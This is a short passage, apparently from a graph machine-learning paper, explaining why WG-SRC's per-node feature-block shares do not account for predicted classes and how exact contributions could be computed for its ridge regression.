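WG-SRC also reports these shares for each node, but they do not explain the node's predicted class. The calculation multiplies the size of each feature by how well that feature separates the classes overall. It ignores the feature's sign and the final classifiers' weights, so a block can have a large share at a node while pushing the node's prediction towards the wrong class. Exact contributions could be computed for the ridge regression, because its scores are a weighted sum of the selected features, as PPNP's are a weighted sum over nodes.
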